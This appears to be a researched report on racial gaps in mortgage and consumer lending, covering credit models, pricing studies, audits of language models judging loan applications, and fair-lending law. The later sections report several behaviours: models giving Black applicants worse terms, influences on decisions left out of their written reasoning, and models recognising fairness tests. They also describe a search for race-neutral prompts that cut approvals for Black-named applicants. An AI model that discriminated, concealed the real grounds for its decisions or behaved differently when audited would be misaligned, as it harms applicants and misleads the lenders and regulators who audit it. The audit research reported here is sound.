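By the economists' figures, the gap between Black and white applicants would have been about 8.5 points instead of 9.1 if lenders had followed the software. Underwriters, who were mostly stricter when they departed from the software, therefore widened the gap slightly. In child protection, by contrast, Allegheny County's hotline workers produced a much smaller racial gap than the score alone would have.

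### People missing from the records

A lender that discourages people from applying can look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender would deny 20 of 100 Black borrowers and 10 of 100 white borrowers if they all applied. If its loan officers talk 10 of those 20 Black borrowers out of applying, it denies 10 of the remaining 90, or 11%. The measured gap falls from 10 percentage points to about 1, although no additional Black borrower gets a loan.

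Bhutta and colleagues looked for such discouragement by comparing the number of mortgage applications with the number of credit checks lenders had run on people seeking a mortgage. People with low scores often dropped out after the check, but at similar rates in each racial group. Overall, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. This is evidence against widespread discouragement, but the credit checks covered only people who already had a mortgage. First-time buyers, who have less experience with lenders, may be more easily discouraged. The economists also cite a 2019 survey in which Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear being denied credit.

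Others apply but leave before the lender decides. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) studies incomplete applications, withdrawals and approved loans that the applicant turns down, as well as denials. According to the mortgage data company iEmergent, about 40% of white borrowers' applications and more than half of Black borrowers' applications in the 2025 data did not end in a loan. Some of these applicants found a better offer elsewhere. But researchers and advocates told Martinez that some lenders deliberately delay applications until the applicant withdraws, which keeps the lenders' denial rates down.

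Race is also missing from about 13% of the applications in Bhutta and colleagues' sample, and lenders denied 15% of these. The economists dropped applications without a valid credit score, so their results do not cover people with too little credit history to have one.

High home prices and strict lending standards shrink the pool of applicants further. Richardson (2026) argues in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* that people who know they cannot afford a home increasingly do not apply, which leaves wealthier applicants. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) found that lenders made about 1.08 million home purchase loans to applicants with credit scores of 601 to 660 in 2000, but only 293,000 in 2025. According to Pew, rising credit scores cannot explain the drop, and many of the would-be borrowers now shut out are young, rural or members of racial minorities.

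## Interest rates and credit models: whether automation narrows or widens gaps

Even among approved borrowers, interest rates can differ between groups. Researchers measure these differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A borrower with a rate of 4.08% pays 8 basis points more than one with a rate of 4.00%, which is about $160 more in the first year on a $200,000 loan.

Software might narrow such gaps because it can set prices from a file, without a loan officer meeting the borrower. But a more accurate model may raise the estimated risk of borrowers who were undercharged under a cruder one, and a lender can use software to charge more where customers have few alternatives. The evidence is mixed, and approvals and prices can move in opposite directions.

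### Rates that credit risk should not explain

Studies of mortgage prices face the objection that lenders know things about a borrower's risk that researchers don't. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, addressed this by studying loans on which the lender bears little of the risk. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac buys a mortgage, it guarantees investors against default and charges a fee for doing so. The part of the fee that depends on credit risk comes mainly from a fixed grid of credit score and loan-to-value bands.

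Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid charges lenders 0.5% of the loan for borrowers with scores of 720 to 739 and 1.5% for those with scores of 660 to 679, at the same loan-to-value ratio. A lender has good reason to charge the lower-scoring borrowers more. But it pays the same 0.5% for everyone in the higher band, and Fannie Mae takes on the risk of default. If Black borrowers in that band pay higher rates than white borrowers with the same loan-to-value ratio, credit risk is a poor explanation.

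Fannie Mae can make a lender buy back a loan that broke its rules. If a lender fears this more for some borrowers, it has a reason to charge them more, and Fannie Mae's pricing grid doesn't capture that reason.

The method follows the legal standard, under which only creditworthiness could justify a disparity. Coots and colleagues cite a 2008 case in which a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" justified worse loan terms for African American borrowers. On that reading, a lender could break the law without any prejudice by charging more wherever customers shop around less.

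A 2019 working version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers when buying a home and 3.6 more when refinancing. The gaps were about 40% smaller at online lenders than at traditional ones, or very roughly 5 and 2 basis points. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Doug Jones cited the research in a letter to financial regulators that year.

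The published version is less favorable to online lenders. Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on government-insured FHA loans, and only for loans from 2009–2015 and refinancings from 2018–2019. The estimated total cost to Black and Latino borrowers is also lower in the published version, at a little over $450 million a year instead of $765 million. Gaps were larger in neighborhoods with many minority residents.

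If online lenders have similar gaps, face-to-face prejudice can't be the main cause, at least at those lenders. Weak competition in some neighborhoods is a more plausible explanation, since software can respond to it just as a loan officer can.

### The reply about discount points

A mortgage's interest rate is only part of its price. Borrowers can pay the lender "discount points" up front, each equal to 1% of the loan, in exchange for a lower rate. They can also accept a higher rate in exchange for money toward their closing costs. A group that more often makes the second choice will have higher rates on average, even if every lender offers everyone the same terms.

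In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) argue that this accounts for the gaps. They studied almost 970,000 FHA loans from 2014 and 2015. For about 158,000 of them, they had data on points from Optimal Blue, whose software lenders use to lock in rates. The FHA insures these loans in full, and its premiums don't depend on the borrower's credit score, so lenders again have little reason to base rates on risk.

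| Compared with white borrowers | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate, no adjustment | 8 basis points higher | 10 basis points higher |
| Interest rate, similar borrowers at the same lender | 3 basis points higher | 1.5 basis points higher |
| Points paid, similar borrowers at the same lender | 0.08 fewer | 0.04 fewer |
| Lender's revenue, as a share of the loan | 0.08% higher | 0.06% higher |

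On a $200,000 loan, a Black borrower who pays 3 basis points more in interest and 0.08 fewer points spends about $60 more a year but saves $160 upfront. The extra interest exceeds the saving after about two years and eight months, if one ignores the value of having the money sooner. The trade may make sense for someone who is short of cash or expects to move soon, but not for someone who keeps the loan for decades.

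Discrimination depends on whether lenders offered the trade on equal terms. Bhutta and Hizmo compared the points that borrowers paid at each interest rate, and the schedules for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers were almost identical. Even minority borrowers with unusually high rates, 40 to 60 basis points above the prime mortgage rate, received as much cash as white borrowers with the same rates.

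At 85 of the 100 largest lenders in the data, Black and white borrowers with the same rate paid upfront amounts within about $250 of each other on a $175,000 loan. Black borrowers paid more at half of the lenders and less at the other half. At three lenders, Black borrowers paid $500 to $900 more, but a few others had large gaps in the opposite direction, so these outliers may be due to chance.

Lenders can earn more from one group even when schedules are equal. Investors pay extra for a mortgage with a high rate, and the lender passes only part of that premium on to the borrower. A loan 30 to 40 basis points above the prime rate sold for about 5.5% more than its face value. The borrower got about 2% of the loan in credits, and the lender kept about 3.5%. The lender's share rises somewhat with the rate, so lenders earned about $130 more on a typical loan to a Black borrower than on one to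 a white borrower.

Bhutta and Hizmo can't rule out that loan officers steered Black borrowers toward the more profitable loans, but they think it more likely that borrowers chose according to their cash needs and preferences. They think so partly because the differences are small and Asian borrowers had the lowest rates and paid the most points. The pattern for Asian borrowers, though, is weak evidence of how loan officers treat Black borrowers.

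Comparing borrowers within the same lender also leaves out the cost of borrowing from an expensive lender, which may matter more to families. The Black–white rate gap shrank when Bhutta and Hizmo made this comparison, which suggests that Black borrowers more often end up at expensive lenders. Those borrowers pay more even if the lender doesn't discriminate among its own customers.

Bhutta and Hizmo show that a gap in interest rates alone is weak evidence of discrimination. Their data contain no Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac loans, so they don't show that the gaps on those loans have the same nondiscriminatory explanation.

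Researchers observe the loan a borrower picked but not the other offers on the menu. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* (Zhang and Willen, 2021) calls this the "menu problem". Suppose white borrowers can get a rate of 4.25% with no points. A similar Black borrower who takes 4.5% and a credit may have wanted the credit. Zhang and Willen therefore tested for differences that borrowers' preferences could not produce. For example, a Black borrower who pays a quarter of a point for the same 4.25% has a worse deal, however much that borrower values cash.

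Zhang and Willen linked Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records from 2018 and 2019 to Optimal Blue's records of rates and points. They found price differences by race that differing preferences cannot explain, particularly among relatively creditworthy borrowers with conforming loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. Bartlett and colleagues' main method covers this market, so discount points probably don't explain all of the gap there. The disagreement over FHA loans is harder to settle because Bartlett and colleagues found higher rates for minorities on those too.

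These findings are not evidence against the risk scores themselves. The grid method compares borrowers whose scores fall in the same band, so any gap it finds comes from what lenders do after scoring. An unfair score would put a borrower in the wrong band before that point.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

Lenders have traditionally predicted default with logistic regression, which captures nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables only if the developer specifies them. A small deposit, for example, may matter a great deal for borrowers with low credit scores and hardly at all for the rest. Machine learning can find such patterns on its own.

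In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used American mortgage data to compare default predictions from traditional and machine-learning models. They found that switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers.

This can happen even when race has no effect on default. Fuster and colleagues illustrate it with a single input $x$, such as a measure of the borrower's finances, whose true relation to default curves upward. A straight-line model misses the curve. If $x$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ among all borrowers and is spread symmetrically around the mean, moving from the best straight line to the true curve changes a borrower's estimated risk by

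$$\Delta(x) = a\left[(x-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2\right]$$

where $a > 0$ measures how sharply the curve bends. Borrowers near the average gain, because their estimated risk falls. Borrowers more than one standard deviation from the average lose. If a group has the same mean but its own variance $\sigma_g^2$, its average change is $a(\sigma_g^2 - \sigma^2)$, so a group whose members differ more from one another loses on average.

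For example, if two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the variance among all borrowers is (1 + 2.25)/2 = 1.625. With $a$ = 1 percentage point, average estimated risk falls by about 0.6 points in the less varied group and rises by the same amount in the more varied one. The better model leaves about 20% of the less varied group worse off, compared with 40% of the more varied group.

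The borrowers who "lose" under the curved model had been getting loans more cheaply than their chance of default warranted, because the straight line underestimated risk at the extremes. The curved model removes that advantage. This is a correction if prices should track risk, but it also widens the gap in the total cost of credit for Black and Hispanic families.

The result could also have a more troubling cause. If Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same recorded finances, a flexible model may infer race from combinations of permitted inputs and charge Black borrowers higher rates. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation and distinguish it from the flexibility in the example above.

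A flexible model might outperform a logistic regression because it infers race from other variables or because it captures nonlinear relationships and combinations of variables. Adding race to the regression helps distinguish these explanations. The regression should then gain much of the flexible model's advantage if that advantage came mostly from inferring race, but little of it if the advantage came from flexibility. Fuster and colleagues concluded that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects.

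This makes the problem harder to regulate. A ban on proxies for race is aimed at triangulation, so a lender could comply fully and flexibility would still have unequal effects. To address those effects, a regulator would have to either limit how accurately lenders predict default or accept the more accurate prices and help borrowers in another way.

In a VoxEU column, the economists report that the unequal effects were strong in the interest rates of borrowers who got mortgages, but that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in the decision whether to lend at all. Both can be true because a crude model gives similar estimates to many people near the cutoff and rejects them all, while a more precise one can identify those who are safe enough to approve at some price. Those newly approved borrowers may still pay high rates.

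These results come from an economic model of lending, so they predict what would happen if lenders adopted the technology and competed using it. They are also subject to the selective labels problem, because the prediction about approvals concerns people for whom the repayment records contain few or no similar borrowers.

### When the data are too thin for any model

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' credit reports contain less useful information. They argue that nearly empty credit reports, which a better model can't make up for, are a large part of the problem in American mortgage lending.

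Imprecision alone can shut out creditworthy people. Suppose 100 applicants include 60 safe people, each with a 5% chance of default, and 40 risky people, each with a 25% chance. A lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 10%. If applicants have full credit files, the score identifies everyone correctly. If they have thin files, it misclassifies a quarter of each type. If they have no files, the lender can only assign everyone the average risk of 13%, so it rejects all of them, including the 60 safe applicants.

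| | Full files | Thin files | No files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe people approved | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Safe people refused | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Risky people approved | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky people refused | 40 | 30 | 40 |

Among people with thin files, the 55 scored as safe have an average default risk of 8.6%, and the 45 scored as risky average 18.3%. If the lender uses those two figures as its estimates, the score is perfectly calibrated. The lender applies the same 10% cutoff to everyone, yet it refuses a quarter of the people with thin files who are actually safe and none of those with full files, although the two groups are equally risky.

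Imprecision lowers a group's chances of approval mainly when lenders are strict enough to reject its average member. A more lenient lender that accepted risks of up to 15% would approve all 100 people with no files, including the 40 it would reject if it knew more.

According to Blattner and Nelson, little of the noise arises because the scoring model can't include protected traits. They estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in approvals by about half. The estimate comes from a simulated mortgage market, and nobody knows how to make scores equally precise in practice, so it is better read as a measure of how much the missing information matters than as a forecast for any policy.

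Blattner and Nelson's result is compatible with Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo's finding that recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials, because Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo took credit scores as given. Their analysis therefore treats a creditworthy applicant with a thin file and a low score as a risky applicant whom the lender refused for a legitimate reason. The remedy that follows from Blattner and Nelson's result is more data about people with thin files. This data is hard to get from past loans, because someone who can't borrow has little chance to build a record of repaying.

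### An audit of fully automated personal loans

The best test of an automated lender's prices comes from personal loans rather than mortgages. Coots and colleagues' December 2025 audit examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 at a platform where software made every approval and pricing decision. The lender earned lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and to men. This was consistent with the errors in the researchers' reconstructed model, which underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's.

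Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the lower profits. The lender might have deliberately sought lower returns from Black borrowers and men, but its targets for both groups were higher than average. These borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, accepting only offers that were cheap for their risk. To check this, the researchers used data on later applicants to estimate what the lender would have earned if everyone it approved had accepted the loan they first requested, and found that the gaps remained.

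Loan data suggest that the lender's actual model made errors similar to the reconstruction's. The rate a borrower pays should rise with the lender's estimate of that borrower's risk, but among people with the same annual percentage rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. A regulator could run the same check without seeing a lender's model, using only rates, repayment records and borrowers' race and sex.

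Coots and colleagues then built a version of the model that used race and gender. It ranked borrowers almost as well as the original did, with an area under the curve of 0.667 instead of 0.665. Yet it would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points, while raising women's approval rate by 1.5 points. A lender that compared only the models' overall accuracy would miss these effects.

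The audit also complicates the worry about triangulation. If the original model had fully reconstructed race from its other inputs, it wouldn't have underestimated Black borrowers' risk in this way. Its failure to do so helped Black borrowers, but women were hurt because it also failed to infer gender.

The audit may understate the gaps between groups. The law forbids the lender to ask about race or gender, so it inferred race from names and locations, and gender from first names, and misclassified borrowers tend to blur the differences. Comparing profits also can't show whether a lender refuses creditworthy Black applicants, because people without loans generate no profits.

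The audit by Coots and colleagues need not contradict Bartlett and colleagues' finding that Black and Latino borrowers pay too much, because the two studies compare prices with different benchmarks. Coots and colleagues use actual defaults, at a lender whose prices are supposed to reflect its own estimate of risk. Bartlett and colleagues use what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for risk. If credit scores understate the average risk of Black mortgage borrowers, those two companies bear the cost, so the lender has no reason to charge more.

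Credit scores may well be wrong on average for some groups. Coots and colleagues cite research that found ordinary credit scores underestimated default risk for Black borrowers, and other work that found they overestimated it for women with poor credit. They expect similar errors at other lenders but warn that the size and even the direction could vary. Scores can also be noisy, as Blattner and Nelson describe, so a score can underestimate risk for Black borrowers as a group and still lead lenders to reject many Black applicants who would have repaid.

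### New credit scores at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac long required lenders to use Classic FICO, an older family of credit scores. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders would be able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead of Classic FICO.

Both newer scores consider how a borrower's balances have changed over time and can count rent payments that appear in the credit report. Blattner and Nelson's findings support adding data of this kind as a remedy, but rent data helps only tenants whose landlords report it. Letting lenders choose between scores could also affect what borrowers pay, because the same borrower may fall in a cheaper cell of the pricing grid under one score than under the other.

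The mortgage studies discussed here all use loans from before the change, so they don't measure its effect by race. That would require both scores for the same applicants, as well as their race, the rates they paid and whether they later fell behind. An increase in approvals of Black applicants could mean that the new score identifies safe borrowers whom Classic FICO missed, or only that it rates more people above the cutoff. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several years of repayment data.

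## Language models asked to judge mortgage applications

Conventional credit models learn from records of who repaid. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast collection of web pages and documents to predict text, and anyone can ask it whether to approve a loan without first training it on loans. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether these models treat Black and white mortgage applicants alike. The models available in 2024 mostly treated them differently. Newer models' decisions are much more even, but some make serious name-related errors when they read bank statements, which is closer to how lenders use them.

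### How paired applications isolate race

The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. In the mortgage version, a researcher describes an applicant's finances to the model, asks for a decision, and then repeats the request with only the stated race or the name changed. Each request starts a fresh conversation, so one answer can't influence the next. If the answers consistently differ, the changed words must be the cause. Researchers who study real denials can't be as sure of the cause, because lenders know things about applicants that the researchers don't.

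The experiment measures how a model responds to a prompt, not harm to actual applicants. Mortgage software is not allowed to use race, so a prompt that states the applicant's race is unrealistic, and a name can suggest social class as well as race. The experiment also can't detect unfairness in how a model weighs finances, because the finances are identical within each pair. A model that puts too much weight on credit scores could reject many creditworthy Black applicants and still give the same answer to both applications in every pair.

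### GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran the first such experiment on mortgages. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data. The public data omit credit scores, so they gave each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn, and labeled each version once as Black and once as white. They sent the resulting 6,000 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and estimated

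$$y_{im} = \beta_1\,\text{CreditScore}_{im} + \beta_2\,\text{Black}_{im} + \phi_i + u_{im}$$

where $y_{im}$ is the model's decision or interest rate for version $m$ of application $i$. The term $\phi_i$ absorbs everything the six versions share, such as income and loan amount, so $\beta_2$ is the effect of the label alone.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving about 95% of applications labeled white and 87% of those labeled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. It also recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider at low credit scores.

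Labeling an applicant Black lowered the model's approval rate by 8.5 percentage points, while a credit score 61 points higher raised it by only 4.3. The label therefore had the same effect on approvals as losing about 120 points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). This figure is so large partly because credit scores had little effect on the model's approvals. They mattered more for interest rates, where the label was equivalent to losing about 30 points.

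The researchers repeated the test on seven other models: Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more across models. The Llama models approved almost everyone, and GPT-4 showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Some of its refusals included the statement that race should not be a factor. When it answered, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. The refusals are themselves a disparity, and a lender would need a rule for handling them.

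Names had much smaller effects than stated race. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with distinctively Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than applicants with white names, and recommended rates 10 basis points higher. Naming the city with the largest Black share of residents in a state, rather than the smallest, raised rates by 6 basis points but did not significantly change approvals. These tests are more realistic than stating race, because a lender's chatbot would usually see a name and address. Results for one cue may not carry over to another, however. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who tested 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

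Bowen and colleagues also added a sentence telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to obey fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. These applications stated the applicant's race, so the test doesn't show whether the instruction also removes the smaller effect of names.

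In conference slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a test that bears on whether the higher interest rates could reflect real risk. It used 1,000 actual loans with known credit scores and repayment records. Among borrowers with similar scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers when told their race. When it wasn't told, the recommended rates did not differ significantly. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, which suggests that the extra charge had no business justification. But the comparison can't rule out a sizable difference in risk. Only about 10% of all the borrowers fell behind, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in late payment runs from about 11 percentage points lower for Black borrowers to 6 points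 higher.

### Short and detailed prompts

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, examined how much the gap depends on the other information in the prompt. In July 2024 they tested five models that anyone can download, using 197 simulated applicants. A short prompt gave only credit score and race, while a detailed one added income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio.

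| Extra interest for Black applicants, in basis points | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that more information generally narrows the gaps. The average gap, ignoring direction, fell from 40 basis points with the short prompt to 18 with the detailed one. But the gap widened for two of the five models, and Command R switched from favoring Black applicants to favoring white ones. All five models disadvantage Black applicants when given the detailed prompt, whereas their gaps almost cancel out with the short one.

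The researchers also replaced the stated race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which is overwhelmingly white. With the detailed prompt, the gaps shrank to between 1 and 16 basis points. Almost all of Brigham Young's students belong to one church, so the models could have been responding to religion.

The researchers doubted that an instruction in the prompt could do more than mask bias, so they altered the models' internal calculations. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers. By comparing these numbers for sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", the researchers found a pattern associated with race. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this pattern as the model judged applications. This cut the gaps by about a third on average, and Mistral's gap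 with the detailed prompt fell from 14 to 4 basis points. The researchers appear to have chosen the best multiple using the same simulated applicants, so the improvement might be smaller for other applicants. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

### More even verdicts from newer models

All of these models were several generations old by late 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested much more recent ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released stronger models by December 2026, but none of the other lending audits tested models as recent as these five.

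The researchers showed the models 12 consumer credit files (not mortgage applications) under 40 names, and did the same with job applications and emergency patients. The models rated each file, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The ranking test in lending was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

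When four files differed only in the applicant's name, the models always ranked them equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Good results on such an obvious test might be weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. So the researchers also spread the names across files of different quality, and the models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time. The rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

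In hiring, the bias has changed direction as models have improved. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models from GPT-3.5 onward and found that newer ones favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The gaps from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how a lender's model would behave now.

Some recent models have small biases in lending that also run in the opposite direction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on decisions that models leave out of their written reasoning. They used 2,500 synthetic loan applications to test Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly models from 2025. A language model proposed traits that might matter, and the researchers generated a pair of applications for each trait, one with it and one without. They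 counted an influence as hidden if it significantly changed approvals but the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without citing gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved ethnic minority applicants 6.0 points more often in one test, and applicants of minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A lender that checked only the written reasons would have missed this.

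Three models approved applicants with better English more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. This could disadvantage immigrants even if a model treats their names fairly. The list of each model's biases is incomplete because it leaves out any influence that the model openly mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the automatically written pairs may differ in more than the intended trait.

### Racial information behind equal decisions

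Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, asked in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* whether a model with equal approval rates could still contain racial information that could change its decisions. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 of which favored the white name. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also treated the names equally. All three are small models, far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026.

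Inside Gemma, however, the average difference between the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer until just before the end. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers changed the model's internal state at layer $l$ from $h^l$ to

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + \alpha\,\mu^l$$

where $\mu^l$ is the average Black-minus-white difference at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In some middle layers, a strength of 40 turned almost all of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into denials. Pushing rejected Black-named applicants in the opposite direction produced hardly any approvals. In Qwen2.5 the intervention worked best on approved Black-named applicants, and in Llama 3.1 it didn't reliably change decisions.

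This shows that the models can distinguish the names internally, but a push 40 times the normal difference never happens in ordinary use. A placebo test using differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same factor gave a weaker push.

In a second experiment, more relevant to lenders, Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. Under the most damaging instruction, which was to consider an applicant's "social credibility", including name and region, Gemma approved 37.6% of white-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. Of the two instructions that didn't mention names, one led to approval rates of 15.6% and 7.8% respectively, and the other made little difference. A lender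 that adds its own instructions to a model therefore can't rely on an audit done without them.

### Errors in reading bank statements

A model can treat applicants equally when deciding on approvals but unequally when checking their documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that loan officers might ask about an applicant's bank statements: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The first four or five were recent when the study appeared in June 2026, though newer versions of several came out later that year. Gemini did best, scoring 80.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included items.

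For the test of names, the researchers added a deposit from a named person to a statement and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. They used ten names for each language and kept the descriptions otherwise identical.

| Deposits flagged as possibly foreign | All seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names | 15.7% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
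| Spanish and French names | 46.4% | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, original script | 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The same names in the Latin alphabet | 52.9% | 100% | 23% | 0% |

The last row matters most in practice, because American bank statements normally use the Latin alphabet. GPT-5.5 made no such errors in that row, so the problem isn't inherent in language models. But a lender using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have received a warning about every one of those deposits.

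A wrong flag may lead a loan officer to ask where the money came from, though the flag alone doesn't cause a denial. Extra questions about ordinary deposits could add to the denials for incomplete or unverifiable information that Bhutta and colleagues found, especially among Hispanic and Asian applicants.

Toles and colleagues reduced the errors by having models rate their confidence in each flagged deposit from 1 to 5 and discarding any rated below 5. The average gap between English and non-English names, with each name in its original script, fell from 58 to 33 percentage points. But on the benchmark's ordinary questions about transactions, the stricter rule raised the share in which GPT-5.5 missed at least one relevant item from 1.3% to 7.7%.

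### What lenders let language models do

The best evidence of real use comes from the same study. Its 47 questions were edited from ones that users had asked a loan assistant chatbot already in operation, such as whether payroll deposits match the applicant's stated employer and which deposits count as large. Toles and colleagues report that lenders have begun using such assistants alongside loan officers. Four of the nine researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped pay for the study, so they know the business well but also have an interest in its growth.

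There is much less evidence that lenders let language models make the final decision. When Bowen and colleagues' early results came out, National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions about new loans. Cook and Kazinnik wrote in 2025 that using a language model directly for lending decisions was not standard practice. In May 2026 Tripathy and Buckmann said the same about using language models as standalone credit models. Language models usually predict less well than conventional models from tables of financial data. Tripathy and Buckmann see more potential in using them to turn written documents into inputs for a conventional model, though this could carry biases into the score.

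Lenders are giving AI more of the work around the lending decision. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes AI agents that shorten application times and handle routine servicing of existing loans. *Digital Mortgage 2026 showcase* (Martinez, 2026), in National Mortgage News, covers an industry event where technology companies demonstrated products meant to automate entire workflows, though a sales demonstration doesn't show how many lenders use them. The Mortgage Bankers Association supports keeping a human involved, according to *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026).

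A loan officer can catch a chatbot's mistake in flagging a deposit, but only by checking the flag instead of passing the question on to the applicant. HMDA data would not reveal these mistakes, because lenders report which underwriting software they used but not whether a chatbot read the bank statements.

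## Lawsuits against lenders and the 2026 changes in discrimination law

A lender in the United States can face a discrimination suit even if its software doesn't receive applicants' race, because some laws cover neutral practices that hurt one group more than another. Borrowers have sued Wells Fargo and Navy Federal Credit Union on this theory, called disparate impact. The two main federal fair lending laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act. In April 2026 the CFPB stopped recognizing disparate impact under ECOA, but the theory still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. Child protection agencies are subject to different laws, which make it hard for a family to challenge a score solely on the ground that its effects differ by race.

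### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that a neutral lending practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionate effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The exception was a practice that met a "legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less unequal means. The quoted wording appears in the rule that deleted it, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026, Federal Register document 2026-07804).

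In an invented example, a lender's model approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. The plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes the gap, such as giving heavy weight to cash savings. The lender then has to justify the practice, for example by showing that borrowers with little saved default more often. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model that gives savings less weight, counts rent payments, and approves 79% of white and 68% of Black applicants with the same default rate. The approval rate for Black applicants would rise from 75% to 86% of the rate for white applicants.

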